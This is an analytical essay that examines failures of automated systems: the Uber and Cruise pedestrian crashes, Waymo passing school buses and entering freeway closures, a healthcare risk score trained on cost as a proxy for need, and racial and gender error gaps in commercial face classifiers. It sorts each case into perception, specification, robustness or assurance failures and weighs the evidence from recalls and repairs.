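The first rule applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² each second. The software then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when this second began. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason.

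Under the second rule, once the one-second period ended, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, which it did 0.2 seconds before impact.

The second rule is a clear specification failure because it treated hitting somebody at 39 mph the same as hitting them at 20 mph. Correct information would not have helped, since the rule applied when the software had calculated that a crash was unavoidable. The risk of false alarms does not justify the rule either, because the car was allowed to brake when braking could still prevent a crash, and an alarm is no more likely to be false when braking would come too late.

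The one-second delay is easier to defend, and it may have mattered less than it seems. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had started braking then under the same limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because its deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² each second and would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Uber later raised the limit on that increase to 20 m/s² each second. With the higher limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. These rough figures ignore any lag in the brakes, but they suggest that the limit on sudden braking did more harm than the delay.

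### The missing backups

Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, also recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. In those tests, the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

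Switching off this automatic braking system fits best under assurance, because it removed an independent check on Uber's software while that software was running. The fit is imperfect because assurance concerns whether people can stop a system, and this check was automatic.

The operator was the remaining check, and her case is one of assurance in the ordinary sense. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Arizona prosecutors later charged her. The NTSB named Uber's poor oversight as a contributing cause. Uber had a camera pointed at its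 operators but rarely checked the footage, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two to one. The NTSB also wrote that prolonged distraction is typical of people who supervise automation, so Uber should have expected it.

### What Uber changed

Uber changed nearly every step in this sequence after the crash. Its software now kept an object's previous positions when the classification changed, and treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Engineers removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. They also moved Uber's radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

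Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking in time to avoid her. This supports the diagnosis of a perception and prediction problem, but it does not show which improvement was responsible. Uber had changed the handling of classification, position history and pedestrian goals, and any one of these changes might have been enough. The simulation also did not test the new braking rules, because the car started slowing too early to need them.

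Volvo's simulation changes fewer things at once, because it only switches the car's factory automatic braking system back on. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force, so several separate repairs pass the counterfactual test. The road's design contributed too, because the median contained a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway. The city later replaced the path with rocks.

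Little evidence shows how the repairs worked on the road. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software had far more distance to assess a hazard before it had to brake than it had in Tempe.

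### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., a woman walked into a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the lane of an approaching Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove forward with her trapped underneath.

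Cruise at first told reporters that its car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", and kept saying so for hours after senior managers had learned otherwise. CNBC and ABC News, among others, published versions of that account. An incident database entry based on that day's news would have described a car that hit somebody through bad luck and then stopped. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, and on 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

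Cruise (2024) later filed reports from two investigations with a state regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Exponent measured times from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
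| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car into a fault state, and it begins to stop |
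| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

In the last seven seconds the car dragged her about 20 feet, an average of about 2 mph, so it can have been near its top speed of 7.7 mph only briefly. It stopped because of the fault in its wheel readings and never registered that a person was underneath. Without that fault, it might have continued for up to 100 feet, looking for a place to pull over.

This evidence is good but less independent than the NTSB's. Cruise hired Exponent and supplied its data, and many pages of the published report are blacked out. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that Quinn Emanuel had both Cruise and GM as clients and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two reports and recommended assuming that both are as favourable to Cruise as possible.

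### The first impact

Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's correctly classified and tracked the pedestrian as she crossed, and it also tracked the Nissan. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the software's predictions for the two were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked only whether either would enter the car's path, not whether they might hit each other. This is a robustness failure, because the check works on most streets but failed when one road user knocked another sideways. Some Cruise employees called the idea of planning for this an "insane hypothetical".

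Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the pedestrian either. It also calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, half a second earlier than it did.

Koopman instead criticizes the Cruise car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds when the woman was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for somebody in a crosswalk. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so if Koopman is right, the fault was in what the car was allowed to do.

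### How the car misread the collision

After a collision, Cruise's software would either keep the car where it was or pull it over, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact came and how severe it seemed.

The software located the point of impact from its last tracking data before the collision. By then the woman was lying so close to the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar, the sensors that measure distance with laser light. Only a raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a collision on the side of the car, although the front bumper had hit her. For a side collision of this kind, it performed a manoeuvre called an outermost lane stop instead of the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal collision.

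The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it moved to find a better place. Exponent called the misread collision the root cause of this movement and the map error a contributing factor.

A wide-angle camera on the left side of the Cruise car showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. Unlike the robot vacuum in Little Rock, the car had a clear enough view but failed to interpret it.

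### Was the rule sound?

The Cruise crash can be read as a perception failure rather than a specification failure, because the car followed a sound rule but the software had the woman's location wrong. A car standing in a traffic lane at night can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance, so it makes sense to move it after a minor bump. San Francisco had also criticised Cruise for cars that stopped and blocked streets. The rule still required an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, so it would have kept the car still if the software had located the woman correctly.

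The other reading is that the rule was wrong because it let the car move without knowing where the pedestrian was. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath it. If it cannot do that, it should wait for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over, having waited only a twentieth of a second. Exponent partly agrees with Koopman, saying that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

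Suppose we rate the harm of blocking a lane while somebody checks the cameras at 1, and the harm of dragging a trapped person at 10,000. These numbers are invented, but with them, moving is justified only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. The software cannot establish that when the car has just hit a person and lost track of her. According to Exponent, the software settled on one location for the impact and based its response on that, so it treated a guess that could be wrong as if it were certain. Giving the software the true state cannot reveal this kind of fault, because the fault lies in what the rule allows when the true state is unknown.

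The first reading has another weakness. When choosing a response, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user. It had therefore in effect recorded a side collision with a person, and the car drove off anyway. Even if the collision had been on the side, the person could have fallen in front of a rear wheel, so it is doubtful that driving off would have been reasonable. The tables that would show how the software graded side collisions with pedestrians are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check how much harm it allowed for.

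Both labels therefore apply. The logs leave little doubt that the software misread the collision, but they also show that a more cautious rule would have prevented the dragging even with the same sensors and the same misreading. Fixing either the misreading or the rule would have been enough here, whereas the robot vacuum needed both a new objective and a new detector.

Notes from a meeting on 3 October show Cruise staff preparing to tell federal regulators that remote assistance had characterised the crash as a minor collision, after which the car was allowed to pull over. The logs rule out this explanation, because the car's software had selected the pullover before any remote worker was connected.

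### The recall

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a software update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. This doesn't settle which reading is right, because the filing describes the remedy only as an update to the "Collision Detection Subsystem", which both detected collisions and chose the response. Cruise could have improved the detection, tightened the response rule or done both. The form lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported".

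Cruise's engineers may have seen the crash as a perception problem. The day after it, they asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect pedestrians close by or underneath. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". In its January 2024 statement, Cruise also acknowledged the map error, but said only that it had updated the software "to address the underlying issues".

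The recall covered only what the cars did after a collision. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, had been investigating more broadly whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. The recall filing does not address cars speeding up towards somebody in a crosswalk or failing to anticipate that two other road users might collide.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That would be rare for one car, but a fleet of 950 cars, each driving an assumed 100 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years.

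The public never found out whether the update worked in driverless service. Cruise installed it in test cars with human supervisors and promised to add it to the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to the road. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides.

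## Waymo cars at stopped school buses and closed roads, 2025 to 2026

Unlike Cruise, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept its cars on the road while it fixed their software. From autumn 2025 it changed the software several times to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses and entering closed roads, and each change tested an idea about the cause.

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. A driverless car that passes one may have missed the signals, which is a perception failure. It may have detected them and followed a rule that let it go anyway, which is a specification failure. Or nobody may have prepared it for that arrangement of bus and road, which is a robustness failure. Each explanation predicts something different about the repairs.

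| If the cause was | Better detection should | A changed rule should |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signals | End the violations | Make little difference |
| A wrong rule | Make little difference | End the violations |
| Unfamiliar arrangements | End some kinds while others appear | End some kinds while others appear |

The test can mislead because a repair can fail if engineers do it badly, even when they have identified the right cause, and it can seem to succeed because of another change in the same release.

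### Stopping and then driving on

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side, past the extended stop arm, while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

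Waymo said that a school bus had blocked a driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. That would be a perception failure, and the explanation is plausible for a car coming from the side.

The school district in Austin, Texas, released bus-camera video of 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. Missed signals could explain why some cars never stopped, but they less naturally explain why a car would stop at the bus and then leave, so the videos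 already gave some reason to suspect more than one cause.

### The rule about getting out of the way

Waymo gave a different explanation when it recalled the software in December. Its cars have features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that was yielding to a school bus could determine that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The cars already had these features, but the problem began only with a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior and reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

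As in the Cruise crash, the failure combined a mistaken belief with a rule that allowed too much. The bus had stopped to load or unload children, so the car was probably not holding it up, and a car that predicted this correctly would have stayed where it was. But the rule was wrong even with perfect information, because it would have moved a car that really was in the bus's way, when the law still required that car to wait. The new prediction method triggered this existing fault.

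Waymo fixed the rule so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It installed the update on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update also included "other enhancements" to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

Waymo tied only 12 citations to this behaviour, all from between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations since mid-August. Some of the 19 may not have reached Waymo as citations by then, but up to seven may have had another cause. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The August release can't have caused any that came before it.

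### After the update

Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that it had updated its software. On 20 November, the school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that the repair had failed and that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo's letter. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused.

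Those five cases are weaker evidence than they look. The last was on 14 November, three days before the software rollout finished, so some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The cases do show that Waymo's reassurance was premature.

The later cases are a better test. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and federal investigators mention another on 14 January. There were at least five in eight weeks. If about five and a half of those weeks were in term, the rate was a little under one per school week, compared with 1.5 before the update. With so few cases, chance could produce a drop of that size. If the rule had been the only cause, changing it should have ended the violations, but they continued.

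Of these incidents, only the one on 12 January has a detailed public account, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

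In that account, the car waited, then left because the agent who was supposed to resolve the uncertainty gave it false information. The old rule was not involved. The failure is closest to a perception failure, combined with an assurance failure. Better detection might have made the question to the agent unnecessary, and so might a rule that kept the car stopped while any sensor registered an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answered. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet named a probable cause.

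Waymo seems to have suspected detection too. In December it collected data on Austin's buses, apparently to improve how its cars recognised and responded to the signals, a school police official told The Texas Tribune (2026). Waymo has since reported receiving no citations after March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That would make sense if missed signals were the main remaining cause and the new data helped. But Waymo hasn't published what it changed between January and March, and retraining the remote staff could have had the same effect. Citations also undercount violations. Waymo says the earliest known case of the faulty rule, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

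In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the repair was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update. How damning this is depends on the period NHTSA counted. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), based on the regulator's document, notes that the total is hidden.

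If 60% of the incidents came after the update, the repair could have mostly worked or not worked at all, depending on when NHTSA stopped counting. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks. If NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026, the period after the update had roughly 36 school weeks, and the weekly rate fell by more than 60%. If it stopped counting at the end of January, that period had only about eight, and the weekly rate rose by more than two thirds.

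Most likely, Waymo correctly identified one cause, but at least one other remained. The recall filing is good evidence for the cause Waymo identified, because the behaviour appeared with a particular release while the streets and buses stayed the same. The January incident is good evidence that another cause remained. It is harder to judge how much unfamiliar arrangements of the car and the bus contributed. The Atlanta car's approach from the side was unusual, but nobody has published the positions of the two vehicles in most of the other cases.

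### Closed roads

Waymo made more rounds of repairs for the closed-road cases of 2026. The table combines Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), with later figures from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

| Date | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix, in which cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures |
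| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software between 16 and 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | No completed repair |
| 9 November | Three more | Stopped freeway rides nationwide |

In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a perception failure. For the Bay Area, Waymo said the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first cause would be a wrong ranking, in which a car enters a closed lane to avoid a less serious hazard. Waymo's wording leaves unclear which fault occurred in which car. The AI Incident Database's summary of all 13 incidents gives only the failure to recognise the closures, so a reader relying on it would not learn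 that wrong priorities were a possible cause.

The June update improved recognition, raised the priority of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. If the incidents had stopped, nobody could have told which change was responsible. The incidents started again, so either one of the changes was inadequate or there was a cause that none of them addressed.

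On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The department connected the construction incidents with those of 18 May. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes its statement that the latest incidents had come "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions".

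These incidents can count as one repeated failure or several new ones, depending on how broadly the failure is described. "Ignoring a closure" covers ramp signs, cones and a line of police cars. On a narrower description, the police cars were a new situation because there were no cones to recognise, which fits the robustness explanation. The Burlingame incident is harder for Waymo to explain as a new situation, because cars entered a construction zone on a Bay Area freeway, which is exactly what the June update was meant to prevent.

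On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. This prevents the incidents but does not show what caused them. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent repair, and Carscoops reported no permanent repair by 30 November.

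The other recall followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Uber's software made a similar mistake in Tempe when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. In both cases the sensors had picked up the essential information, but the software did not retain it. Waymo finished the update for this fault on 6 November, too recently for the absence of further crashes to be strong evidence that it works.

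The clearest diagnosis of the year came from a recall over flooded roads. In May, after floodwater swept one of its cars off a road in San Antonio, Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". This description places the fault in the car's response, since the car had detected the danger. By October Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

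In the flood recall, the first school-bus recall and part of the June freeway recall, Waymo described cars that could detect a hazard and still prioritize something else or respond too weakly. Changing the order of two priorities in one situation may not resolve conflicts between other priorities, which would explain why new forms of the problem kept appearing. This is only an inference from short filings, and a fleet that drives millions of miles a week would meet some new problems however well Waymo had set the cars' priorities.

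### What the crash rate leaves out

Waymo's overall safety record is good. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported that November. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

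That figure has almost no bearing on why the cars passed school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus violations or the closed-lane incidents, so none of them counts as an injury crash or affects the rate, however many there were.

An average can also hide a serious weakness in rare conditions. Suppose a fleet has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on 99% of its miles, and ten times as many on the remaining 1%, which are near school buses and roadworks. It would still have 80% fewer injury crashes overall. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are that dangerous near buses.

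Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), so they can't have been generally unable to recognise a school bus. But the low rate of violations doesn't help choose among the other explanations, because a rule that misfires only when the car seems to be in the way, a stop arm hidden from a side street and an odd road layout would each cause violations only occasionally.

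Comparisons with human drivers have a similar limit. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, detection and braking worked well. But a comparison that starts both drivers in the same situation can't show whether 17 mph was too fast for that street. NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off time.

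Austin's school police compared Waymo with human drivers. About 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a school bus in the autumn term did not get a second ticket, while Waymo kept getting them. "The Waymos were not learning", the department's assistant chief told The Texas Tribune. The comparison is unfair as a measure of safety, because it sets a whole fleet against individual drivers who each cover far fewer miles, but it does offer some evidence about the cause. A ticket can change only one driver's habits, whereas Waymo sent its update to every affected car, so each violation after 17 November involved software that was supposed to include the fix.

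## A health score and face analysis software: two different failures called biased data

Waymo put several changes into each software release, so its repairs seldom showed what had caused a failure. Researchers could identify causes more easily in two earlier systems, a program that scores patients' health risks and software that classifies faces as male or female, because they could test different versions of each on the same patients or photographs. Both systems affected ordinary people, though neither was a household product. Health systems and insurers used the score, and software developers built the face analysis into their own products.

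Both systems became known as biased. Fortune (2018) called Microsoft's face software biased and presumed that the company had trained it on too few photographs of darker-skinned women. Two years later, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discussed the health score and a similar fault in face detection together in a Nature article about "discriminatory relationships in data". Stoyanovich and Wood reprint that article for data science students, alongside the original study of the score, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. "Biased data" fairly describes what probably went wrong with the face software, but the health score's data were accurate, and more of them would not have helped.

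### What the health score predicted

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used piece of this software at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores from the software were in the top 3%. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

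At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To estimate how this affected who got places, the researchers ran a simulation in which they repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients on either side of it were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

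Outsiders can rarely explain such a gap, but this team had the program's inputs, outputs and objective. The program takes a year of insurance claims, excluding race, and predicts the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The label is therefore cost, used as a proxy for need. Much of the industry made the same choice, which seemed reasonable because sicker people usually cost more and one aim of the care programmes is to save money.

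Cost measures the care people receive, which can be less than the care they need. Caring for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than caring for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but patients may also need transport, time off work and childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, the patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

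Write *S* for the score, *C* for the next year's cost and *H* for the number of chronic conditions. A score is calibrated for cost if patients with equal scores go on to cost the same on average, whatever their race:

E[*C* | *S*, Black] = E[*C* | *S*, white]

The program's scores were almost calibrated for cost across the two groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who compared the predictions only with the label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. But the scores were not calibrated for illness, because Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score.

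This is a specification failure, and better information would not have prevented it. Because Black patients generate lower costs at the same level of illness, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health", as the researchers put it. The program predicted costs as its makers intended, without exploiting a loophole.

### The relabelling experiments

The researchers then trained three new predictors on the same patients, varying only the label and again leaving out race. The table describes the 3% of patients each predictor rated as highest risk.

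| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, to 26.7%. The new group accounts for less of the total spending, which is a loss only if the aim is to find the most expensive patients. The share is still far below the 46.5% in the simulation, which used patients' actual illnesses. That information isn't available in advance, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a relabelled score would achieve.

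The manufacturer reproduced the problem in its own records of 3,695,943 patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. It then helped the team run a larger experiment, which kept the same patients, inputs and training process but trained the model to predict an index combining health and cost instead of cost alone. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

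Few repairs in this field come so close to a clean counterfactual test, but the 84% figure probably overstates somewhat how much the new index helps, because the researchers measured bias by counting chronic conditions and training on the index directly rewards predicting health. Recorded illness can also understate need, because a person who seldom sees a doctor gets fewer diagnoses. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that proxy outcomes can reflect access to care more than the burden of disease. The result also comes from records, not from use in clinics. When Obermeyer and colleagues published, they and the manufacturer were still working towards a version for release.

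The doctors who made the final decisions did very little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health from that same group would have given 26.9%.

### Who the face software got wrong

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software misclassified in spring 2017, with the three lighter skin types combined into one category and the three darker types into another.

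| Software | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

These mistakes probably came mainly from the photographs and the training examples, because the objective did not favour them. A classifier trained to predict "female" or "male" is penalised for calling a woman a man, whatever her skin colour.

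Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in the South African photographs and nobody else, even though those photographs were consistent in quality. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone because its parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members, and they wanted to check whether poor photographs explained the errors, which would make this a perception failure. That was plausible because camera settings often expose lighter skin better and the African photographs as a whole varied more in quality.

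The evidence about training examples was less direct, because none of the companies disclosed what data it had used. The researchers instead examined two public benchmarks, which are collections of photographs for testing such software. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for age and gender classification, the figures were 86.2% and 7.4%. In the parliamentary collection, they were 53.6% and 21.3%.

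A lopsided benchmark explains how a company could miss the problem, though it does not prove that the training data were lopsided too. If Microsoft's error rates from the table applied to the mix of people in IJB-A, the overall error rate would be about 2.2%. On the parliamentary photographs, the overall rate was 6.3%, and most of the errors were on photographs of darker-skinned women.

Skin colour may not be the whole explanation. Face++ classified darker-skinned men more accurately than any other group, so darker skin alone did not make the software fail. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin type may correlate with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. That would still be a data failure, but adding photographs by skin colour alone might not fix it.

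### The updates and what the companies disclosed

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the parliamentary photographs through them (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, to about 1.5% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. The software still sorted faces into the same two classes, so the improvement did not come from choosing a new label. The photographs were also unchanged, so they must already have contained enough information to classify at least the women whom the new versions got right.

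Microsoft said in June 2018 that its update involved three changes. It had expanded and revised its training and benchmark data, started collecting more data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. The company did not publish the make-up of the new training set or how much each change contributed. IBM also stressed the importance of data but gave no such details. The face audits are therefore weaker evidence of a data failure than the relabelling experiment is of a specification failure.

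The companies may also have tuned their software to the test. The researchers had not shared the collection, but their paper described it well enough for anyone to rebuild it from parliamentary websites. In its own version of the audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the classifications in which its software was more than 99% confident.

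Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women in August 2018. This suggests that the improvement at the companies in the first audit did not come from general progress in the industry, though nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's products a year earlier.

Researchers who train their own classifiers can supply some of the missing evidence. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports how unevenly common face datasets cover age, race and gender, and finds matching gaps in the accuracy of classifiers trained on them. Changing the data narrowed the gaps considerably. This supports the data explanation for software of this type, although it can't show what Microsoft's engineers did in 2018.

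### What recent audits find

Face datasets are still unbalanced. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports an audit of widely used datasets that used a ten-point scale of skin tones. None of them, including FACET and FairFace, which were designed for testing fairness, had a significant share of the five darkest tones. The audit used software to classify skin tone, so its percentages contain errors, but the skew towards lighter skin is large.

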